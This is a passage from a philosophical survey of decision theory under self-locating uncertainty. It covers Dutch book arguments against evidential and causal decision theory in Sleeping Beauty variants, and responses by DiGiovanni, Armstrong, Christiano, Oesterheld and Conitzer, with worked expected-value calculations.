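Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) makes a defence of this kind. It is mainly about Briggs's bets against evidential thirders, but its reasoning also applies to the coloured rooms. If Beauty can commit herself in advance, she compares policies on Sunday. Taking both bets loses 2, while taking bet 1 and always refusing bet 2 has an expected value of +1. Under EDT, she should commit to the second policy, so the bookie has no sure win.

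If she can't commit, she still has to decide when she wakes in the white room, and DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to decide as if it were still Sunday. BG, the world in which accepting would have been a mistake, is not the actual one. She should consider how likely the remaining worlds are and what her choice indicates about the other room, and both considerations seem to favor accepting. DiGiovanni compares her to someone facing a predictor who tosses a coin. On one result the predictor asks her for money, and on the other he pays her a larger sum if he predicts that she would have handed it over. Before the toss, it makes sense to commit to paying. But DiGiovanni thinks someone who first meets the predictor after losing the toss should keep her money.

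One objection is that Beauty is inconsistent over time. If she would commit on Sunday to ignoring Monday's calculation, it is hard to see in what sense she endorses that calculation. DiGiovanni replies that EDT ranks only the available acts. A commitment removes some acts, so refusing bet 2 when bound does not conflict with accepting it when free.

This answers the charge of contradiction, but the policy is still costly. Beauty would pay up to 3 on Sunday to stop herself from doing what she will consider rational on Monday. New information can't fully explain this change, since a causal Beauty learns the same thing from the white room, rules out the same world and still does what she would have planned on Sunday. The evidential Beauty departs from her plan because she combines that information with the winnings in the other room.

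A critic might instead hold, as a basic principle, that choices should follow whichever policy was best by the original probabilities. DiGiovanni doesn't claim to refute this. He objects that anyone who starts from that principle has already rejected Beauty's choice on Monday, and the Dutch book gives them no further reason to reject it. In an addendum to the post, he quotes the philosopher Brian Hedden, who in 2015 defended the view that rationality applies to a person at a particular time and not to a whole life. Separate people can predictably do badly together without any of them being irrational, and Hedden thinks the same is true of one person's earlier and later selves. He therefore thinks that a Dutch book spread over several days assumes what it is meant to prove.

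Hedden's point limits what the sure loss can prove on its own. Someone who doesn't think that Monday's choices should be judged by Sunday's preferences has no reason to add up the two days' bets. But the loss is still real, since Beauty wants the same thing on both days, and over many runs of the experiment evidential Beauties would lose 2 each time, while causal ones would win 1 on average.

### Changing the credences instead

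Another response to such bets is to keep EDT and change what Beauty believes, but DiGiovanni also argues against this. If people should choose how they update their beliefs so that it works well with their decision theory, someone unsure whether to follow EDT or CDT would have to adjust her beliefs about the world to match her confidence in each theory. She would also have to adjust them to how much she cared about other people in her position. He can think of no other subject in which beliefs should depend on such things.

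Conitzer's bets strengthen this part of his case. An evidential thirder can avoid a sure loss on Briggs's bets by becoming a halfer, but in the coloured rooms a halfer faces a sure loss too. An evidential Beauty who is certain that she chooses alike in both rooms would refuse bet 2 only if her credence in Opposite were below 4/7, and it is 2/3.

DiGiovanni adds a case in which the halfer has the opposite problem. Ten people enter a room and God tosses a coin. On Heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and on Tails they all do. Everyone in red is offered a bet that wins 1 + C on Heads and loses 1 on Tails. Suppose you find yourself in red and care only about your own money. A halfer reasons that someone was bound to be in red, keeps her credence in Heads at 1/2, and accepts for any C above 0. Before the toss, however, her chance of being the one in red on Heads was only 1/10,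 so the bet was worth

1/2 × 1/10 × (1 + C) − 1/2

which is negative whenever C is less than 9. With Conitzer's bets, the evidential halfer gives the worlds with more betting occasions too much weight, and here she gives them too little. No single rule for forming credences makes EDT agree with Sunday's plan in every case.

In the comments on the post, a critic argued that Beauty can count an extra awakening in her probabilities or in her payoffs, but not in both. The critic compared combining thirding with EDT to following two recipes for purple paint at once, adding red both before and after the blue, so that the result isn't purple. DiGiovanni answered that a theory of belief and a theory of choice are not two recipes for the same thing. Also, the raised probability in the coloured rooms comes from ordinary evidence and can't be left out, so anyone who accepts the comparison has to change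 how Beauty counts her payoffs.

### Why most agents might stop updating

Wei Dai raised a different difficulty in the same discussion. Suppose you expect your later self to act against your present preferences, but you don't want to fix a detailed policy now because your later self will be better at working one out. You would do best to become updateless, so that your later self looks for the policy that is best by today's probabilities. Most agents at most times would then descend from agents who had done this. Dai would find it strange if the kind of updating that DiGiovanni defends were correct but almost nobody did it.

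DiGiovanni replied that those agents don't update because their predecessors committed them to not updating, and nobody has committed him. If he became updateless now, he would also still be relying on everything he had already learned. Dai then asked why DiGiovanni shouldn't act as though he had made the same resolution at fifteen, since he would have made it then if he had known about the idea. DiGiovanni answered that, from his current perspective, there is no mistake to correct.

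The number of agents who have bound themselves does seem a poor guide to what an unbound agent should do. But Dai's question shows how temporary this kind of updating is. An agent who follows DiGiovanni's advice will stop updating on any future evidence as soon as she gets a good chance to.

### Reasons and patterns of choice

DiGiovanni returned to the subject in *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), where he argues that the intuition that a choice is right or wrong doesn't justify anything by itself. Saying that you should choose an act means that there are reasons for it, and the justification has to come from those reasons. He is also suspicious of objections that apply only to a pattern of choices across several situations, because they don't explain what is wrong with any one of the choices. He thinks this arguably undermines most Dutch book arguments, though he says there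 is much more to discuss. Someone who wants to avoid such losses can add commitments to her existing beliefs and decision theory without replacing either.

This objection would be serious if the sure loss were Conitzer's only argument. But he also identifies a fault in the single choice, the selection bias in how Beauty counts her winnings in black rooms. DiGiovanni would presumably reply that it isn't a bias to ignore a world that you know is not actual. So they disagree about whether a world that Beauty has ruled out should still affect her choice, and the size or certainty of the loss can't settle that.

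### How far Conitzer takes the result

Conitzer calls the argument a "serious blow" to EDT, but he doesn't think his Dutch book can be applied to many of the theory's best-known cases, because they don't involve other choices by the same agent or by someone like her. In Newcomb's problem, a demon has put a large sum in a closed box only if he predicted that you would take that box alone and leave a smaller sum beside it. EDT tells you to leave the smaller sum, because doing so is evidence that the large sum is in the box. In other cases, your choice is evidence that you have a brain lesion. An evidential theorist might therefore restrict her theory to cases like these.

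He doubts that she can do this coherently, and it is hard to see which evidential links she would keep and which she would give up. If the demon makes his prediction by running an exact copy of you, your choice is evidence about his prediction only because it is evidence about what the copy chose, which is the kind of link she has given up. The restriction would also remove a halfer's protection against Hitchcock's bets. Even if someone finds a workable restriction, Conitzer thinks what remains of EDT will have taken a "glancing blow" that should worry anyone sympathetic to it.

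## Decision rules that avoid the loss

An evidential theorist who can't find a workable restriction of her theory can look for a different rule. A causal Beauty refuses bet 2, and so does anyone who still uses Sunday's probabilities when she chooses on Monday. Both rules have drawbacks, though, and causal decision theory is open to a different sure loss.

### Causal decision theory with thirding

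In the coloured rooms, a causal theorist avoids the loss whether she is a halfer or a thirder, since both have the same credences there. Elsewhere she needs to be a thirder, because Hitchcock's bets guarantee a causal halfer a loss. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves that a causal thirder's choices maximise her expected payout, as judged before the experiment (ex ante), in what he calls additive games. In these games, the coin tosses alone determine how often Beauty wakes and what she sees each time, and the amount an action adds to her payout doesn't depend on what she does at other awakenings.

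The proof splits Sunday's expected total into separate sums, one for each thing Beauty might see. Each awakening contributes the probability of its world times what her action earns there. Once she is awake, a thirder's credence in each awakening that fits her evidence is proportional to that same probability, so she ranks her options in the same order as their contributions to Sunday's total. In white rooms, for example, she calculates on waking that accepting bet 2 is worth −2. Multiplying this by her 3/4 chance of seeing white gives −1.5, the bet's contribution to Sunday's total. The result also rules out a sure loss, since she could always refuse every bet.

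Evidential halfers have no such guarantee, even in additive games where nobody can lose money. In Conitzer's example, a three-sided coin lands Heads, Tails or Edge with equal probability. Beauty wakes once in a white room on Heads, once in a black room on Tails, and once in each on Edge. Each time she wakes, she presses Left, which pays 3 unless the coin landed Edge, or Right, which pays 2 only if it did. On Sunday, always pressing Left is worth 2/3 × 3 = 2 and always pressing Right is worth 1/3 × 4 = 4/3. When she wakes in a white room, she rules out Tails. Left is then worth 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, while Right seems to be worth 1/2 × 4 = 2 because she also counts the 2 she would win in the black room. The same reasoning applies in a black room, so she always presses Right and earns 4/3 on average instead of 2.

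The causal thirder's guarantee does not hold when the payoff from one choice depends on the others. In Conitzer's Three Awakenings, there is no coin, and Beauty wakes three times, can't tell the days apart, and presses Left or Right each time. She gets 200 if she never presses Right, 300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and 100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she is sure that her choices on the other two days match each other. Pressing Right now then raises her payout from 200 to 300 if both are Left, and from 0 to 100 if both are Right. So a causal Beauty always presses Right and gets 100, while an evidential Beauty always presses Left and gets 200.

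Letting her randomise only partly helps. Her best plan is to press Right with a probability of about 0.15, which pays about 221 on average. A causal thirder who expects to follow this plan has no reason to deviate from it, but if she expects to press Right every time, she has no reason to deviate from that either.

This fits a general result that Caspar Oesterheld and Conitzer presented in 2022, building on work by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues prove it again in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023). An evidential halfer would stick to any policy that is best ex ante, and a causal thirder would stick to any policy that an evidential halfer would stick to. Neither statement holds in reverse, so a causal thirder may settle for a policy that an evidential halfer would abandon.

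That seems to favour the evidential halfer, but the result assumes her choice is evidence only about what she chooses in awakenings where she has exactly the same information. It therefore doesn't cover an evidential theorist who treats her choice in a white room as evidence about what she chooses in a black one.

### A sure loss for causal decision theory

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who offers two boxes for 1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither. The day before, the seller predicted his choice and put 3 in each box that she expected him to leave. Her prediction is right with probability 3/4, so whichever box he buys is worth, on average,

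1/4 × 3 − 1 = −0.25

An evidential theorist buys nothing. A causal theorist ignores what his choice indicates about the prediction. He knows that at least one box contains money, so his credences for the two boxes add up to at least 1 and one of them is at least 1/2. Buying that box seems to give him an expected gain of at least 1/2 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so he buys it.

To make the loss certain, the seller offers the buyer on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for 0.20. The buyer can't bind himself to refuse the boxes, and he knows he will buy one. On Monday he treats Tuesday's purchase like any other foreseeable event, so he expects to lose 0.25 on it. He therefore pays the 0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

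The seller doesn't need to know more than the buyer when she makes her offers, because someone else can make the prediction and fill the boxes. The prediction doesn't have to be very accurate either. If it is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she still profits on average from the boxes by replacing the 3 with any amount between 2 and 2/(1 − 2ε). The buyer could try to be unpredictable by tossing a coin, but under CDT he never strictly prefers to. If the seller can see whether he tosses one, she can also discourage it by emptying the boxes when he does.

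The same trick works on an evidential Beauty. On Sunday she expects to accept bet 2 and lose 3 on average, so she would pay a bookie 2 not to offer it, and that loss is certain too. Changing from EDT to CDT therefore replaces a vulnerability when making linked choices on different evidence with a vulnerability to anyone who can predict the agent better than chance.

### Anthropic decision theory

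In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) tries to work out what Beauty should do without deciding what she should believe about her place in the experiment. He uses only what halfers and thirders agree on, such as the probability of each world before the experiment, Beauty's preferences, and the fact that identical copies of her make the same decision.

He begins with three principles:

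- Beauty can commit her later selves to a choice, unless they will forget the commitment or have different preferences.
- How a problem came about doesn't matter. If the agents, options, outcomes and probabilities are the same, the decision should be the same.
- If two problems allow the same combinations of linked choices, with the same results for each agent, the decision should again be the same.

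A causal theorist might object that the principle about linked choices brings in evidential reasoning. Armstrong answers that any agent, including a causal one, would want other agents and her own future copies to follow the principle.

His main example is a coupon that pays 1 on Tails, which Beauty can buy for a price x each time she wakes in the original problem. If she cares about the total winnings of all her awakenings, buying is worth

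1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2

so she pays up to 2/3, as a causal thirder would. If she cares about the average winnings per awakening, buying is worth 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x, so she pays up to 1/2.

How much a selfish agent will pay depends on whom she counts as herself. Suppose a machine creates two identical women on Tails but only one of them, chosen at random, on Heads. If each woman cares only about her own body, she ignores the Heads world in which only the other woman exists. Buying a ticket that costs x and pays 1 on Tails is then worth 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/4 × x to her, so she pays up to 2/3. If she counts whichever woman exists on Heads as herself, she pays up to 1/2. Armstrong argues that Briggs's and Hitchcock's betting arguments for thirding rely on unstated assumptions of this kind about how much the copies value one another.

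The coloured rooms need Armstrong's full anthropic decision theory because white and black rooms are not identical. The theory relies on a self-confirming linking, his term for a restriction on the agents' joint choices that holds if they all believe it. An agent who follows the theory adopts such a linking with any agent who would do the same. She then chooses the option with the highest expected value given the linking, using the probabilities from before the experiment.

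Armstrong doesn't work through Conitzer's bets, but the theory extends to them easily. If Beauty believes that she chooses alike in white and black rooms, she reasons alike in both, which makes the belief true. With a shared payoff, accepting bet 2 is then worth −3, just as it was on Sunday, so she declines. The answer doesn't depend on the shared payoff. In Conitzer's version with two women, suppose White cares only about her own winnings. She wins 9 if both women wake and loses 24 if only she does, so the linked policy is worth 1/2 × 9 − 1/4 × 24 = −1.5 to her.

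Beauty avoids the loss because she still counts BG, the world without a white room, even when she is in a white room. DiGiovanni would object to this. Armstrong admits that the theory is also incomplete, because agents with different goals need an agreed way to divide the gains from cooperating, and he doesn't supply one. He therefore claims only that following the theory is useful in such cases, not that rationality requires it.

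### Evidential decision theory without updating

EDT also values bet 2 at −3 if Beauty keeps using Sunday's probabilities. In his essay on double counting, Christiano argues that an evidential theorist should calculate this way, using her prior probabilities without updating them first. In his example, you give a mathematical statement a credence of 1/2, and then a calculator that is right 99% of the time outputs "true". Someone offers you a bet that wins 1 if the statement is true and loses 1,000 if it is false. For a single person with a credence of 99%, the bet is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01.

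Now suppose that the universe is so large that N copies of you have such calculators, and you care about their total winnings. Everyone whose calculator says "true" decides as you do. There are 0.99N of them if the statement is true and 0.01N if it is false. If you update first, accepting seems to be worth

0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × (0.01N × 1,000) = +0.88N

You have now counted the calculator's reliability twice, once in your credence and once in the number of copies who bet. With the prior probabilities, accepting is worth

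1/2 × 0.99N − 1/2 × (0.01N × 1,000) ≈ −4.5N

and you refuse. The calculator's answer still matters, because it determines how many copies are in your position in each case. Christiano thinks that the usual arguments for updating only show how you should bet, and the second calculation already gives the right bets. They don't show that EDT should start from updated credences.

An evidential halfer could agree and still think her own way of updating is harmless. In such a large universe, some copies see "true" and others see "false" whatever the answer is. The Halfer Rule therefore excludes no world, so her credence stays at 1/2 and she refuses the bet.

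She also avoids another problem raised in the comments on the essay. An evidential thirder has 10 to give to charity and could spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning 100. If she wins, she will make 1,000 copies of herself with exactly her present evidence, so there would be 1,001 people in her position if she wins and one if she loses. Her credence in winning therefore rises to 10.01/11, or 91%, and the ticket seems to be worth 91, whereas a halfer's credence stays at 1%.

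Conitzer's bets do guarantee the halfer a loss, which is why Lukas Finnveden considers them a stronger argument than either of these. In the white room, her update only excludes BG, a world where she could never have had her present evidence, and that is enough to make her accept bet 2. Finnveden concludes that EDT shouldn't be combined with any updating on observations.

Christiano does allow excluding worlds where the decision makes no difference. This is harmless because such worlds add the same amount to every option. BG isn't one of them, since a Beauty who makes the same choice in both colours also decides whether she loses 24 there.

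### Bets on two unproved statements

If evidence from observation causes this trouble, evidence from reasoning might too. The following case comes from a comment on Christiano's essay, which its author extended in 2026. Suppose you are one of two people who each try to prove a different mathematical statement. The statements are independent, each has a probability of 1/2, and each attempt succeeds exactly when the statement is true.

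A bookie sells you one bet before you start, and a second if you find a proof. The table shows what you win or lose.

| | Both true | Only yours true | Yours false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | −1 | +1.1 | 0 |
| After your proof | +0.7 | −1.2 | no bet |
| Total | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0 |

The first bet is worth 1/4 × 1.1 − 1/4 × 1 = 0.025 to you, so you accept. After your proof, your credence that both statements are true is 1/2. If they are, the other person has a proof too and presumably bets as you do. Under EDT, and with both people's winnings counted, the second bet is worth

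1/2 × 1.4 − 1/2 × 1.2 = +0.1

and you accept again. As posted, the bets leave you with nothing lost if your statement is false, so they aren't quite a Dutch book. A fee of 0.01 on the first bet fixes this. You still want that bet, and you now lose at least 0.01 in every case.

According to a reply that matched these bets to Conitzer's two Beauties, the problem isn't specific to proofs, since two researchers who each measure a different physical constant would face it too. Whether it arises depends on whose choices you treat as linked to your own.

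So an evidential theorist who stops updating on observations has the same reason to stop updating on proofs. The example's author considers the argument somewhat weaker for proofs, partly because the lottery problem has no logical counterpart. A proof would still be useful without updating, because a policy can specify what to do once you have one. But the policy needs probabilities from before the proof, and it is unclear where these should come from for a statement you had never considered.

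### Identifying with whatever is linked to you

Oesterheld has suggested changing who Beauty thinks she might be. In a LessWrong comment, he noted that Conitzer's example limits one of Oesterheld's own results about EDT and halfing, which held only for correlations between people who observe the same thing. His possible solution was, roughly, that you identify with everything in the world that is perfectly correlated with you, though he had other reasons for the idea.

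In the coloured rooms, Beauty would then treat every white or black awakening as one that might be her current one. Every world contains at least one such awakening, so a halfer rules out no worlds, gives Opposite a credence of 1/2 and values bet 2 at −3 under EDT. This class resembles the reference classes that Conitzer rejected, but the links between choices define it, rather than the bets.

The drawback is that Beauty has to give BG a credence of 1/4 while looking at a white wall. If she really believes this, she is ignoring plain evidence. If it is only a number for making decisions, the proposal is hard to distinguish from EDT without updating. Requiring perfect correlation is another weakness, because a bookie can exploit much weaker correlations. A Beauty who is only 99% confident that she makes the same choice in both rooms wouldn't identify with her other self, and would still accept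 bet 2.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, develop a related idea that allows for imperfect links, but they combine it with CDT. Suppose the demon in Newcomb's problem predicts your choice by simulating you, and the boxes hold 1,000,000 and 1,000. If you think you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, taking only the closed box is better by

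1/2 × 1,000,000 − 1/2 × 1,000 = 499,500

even for a causal theorist, since the simulation's choice causes the demon to fill the box. Cooper and colleagues extend this to anything whose behaviour depends on your policy, and they give more weight to things that respond more strongly to it. They don't require these things to share your evidence. If twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma wore differently coloured shoes and each ruled out being the other, CDT could again fail to support the best policy. The authors cite Conitzer's Dutch book as a sign that EDT can have the same problem.

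They prove that if the dependence is smooth, a causal theorist with such beliefs can always endorse the policy that is best ex ante, though she may also endorse bad ones. In one of their examples, a Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin who chooses twice, the best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88. She could also settle on never cooperating, or on cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy available. If the dependence can jump, then in some cases no reasonable beliefs of this kind lead her to endorse the best policy.
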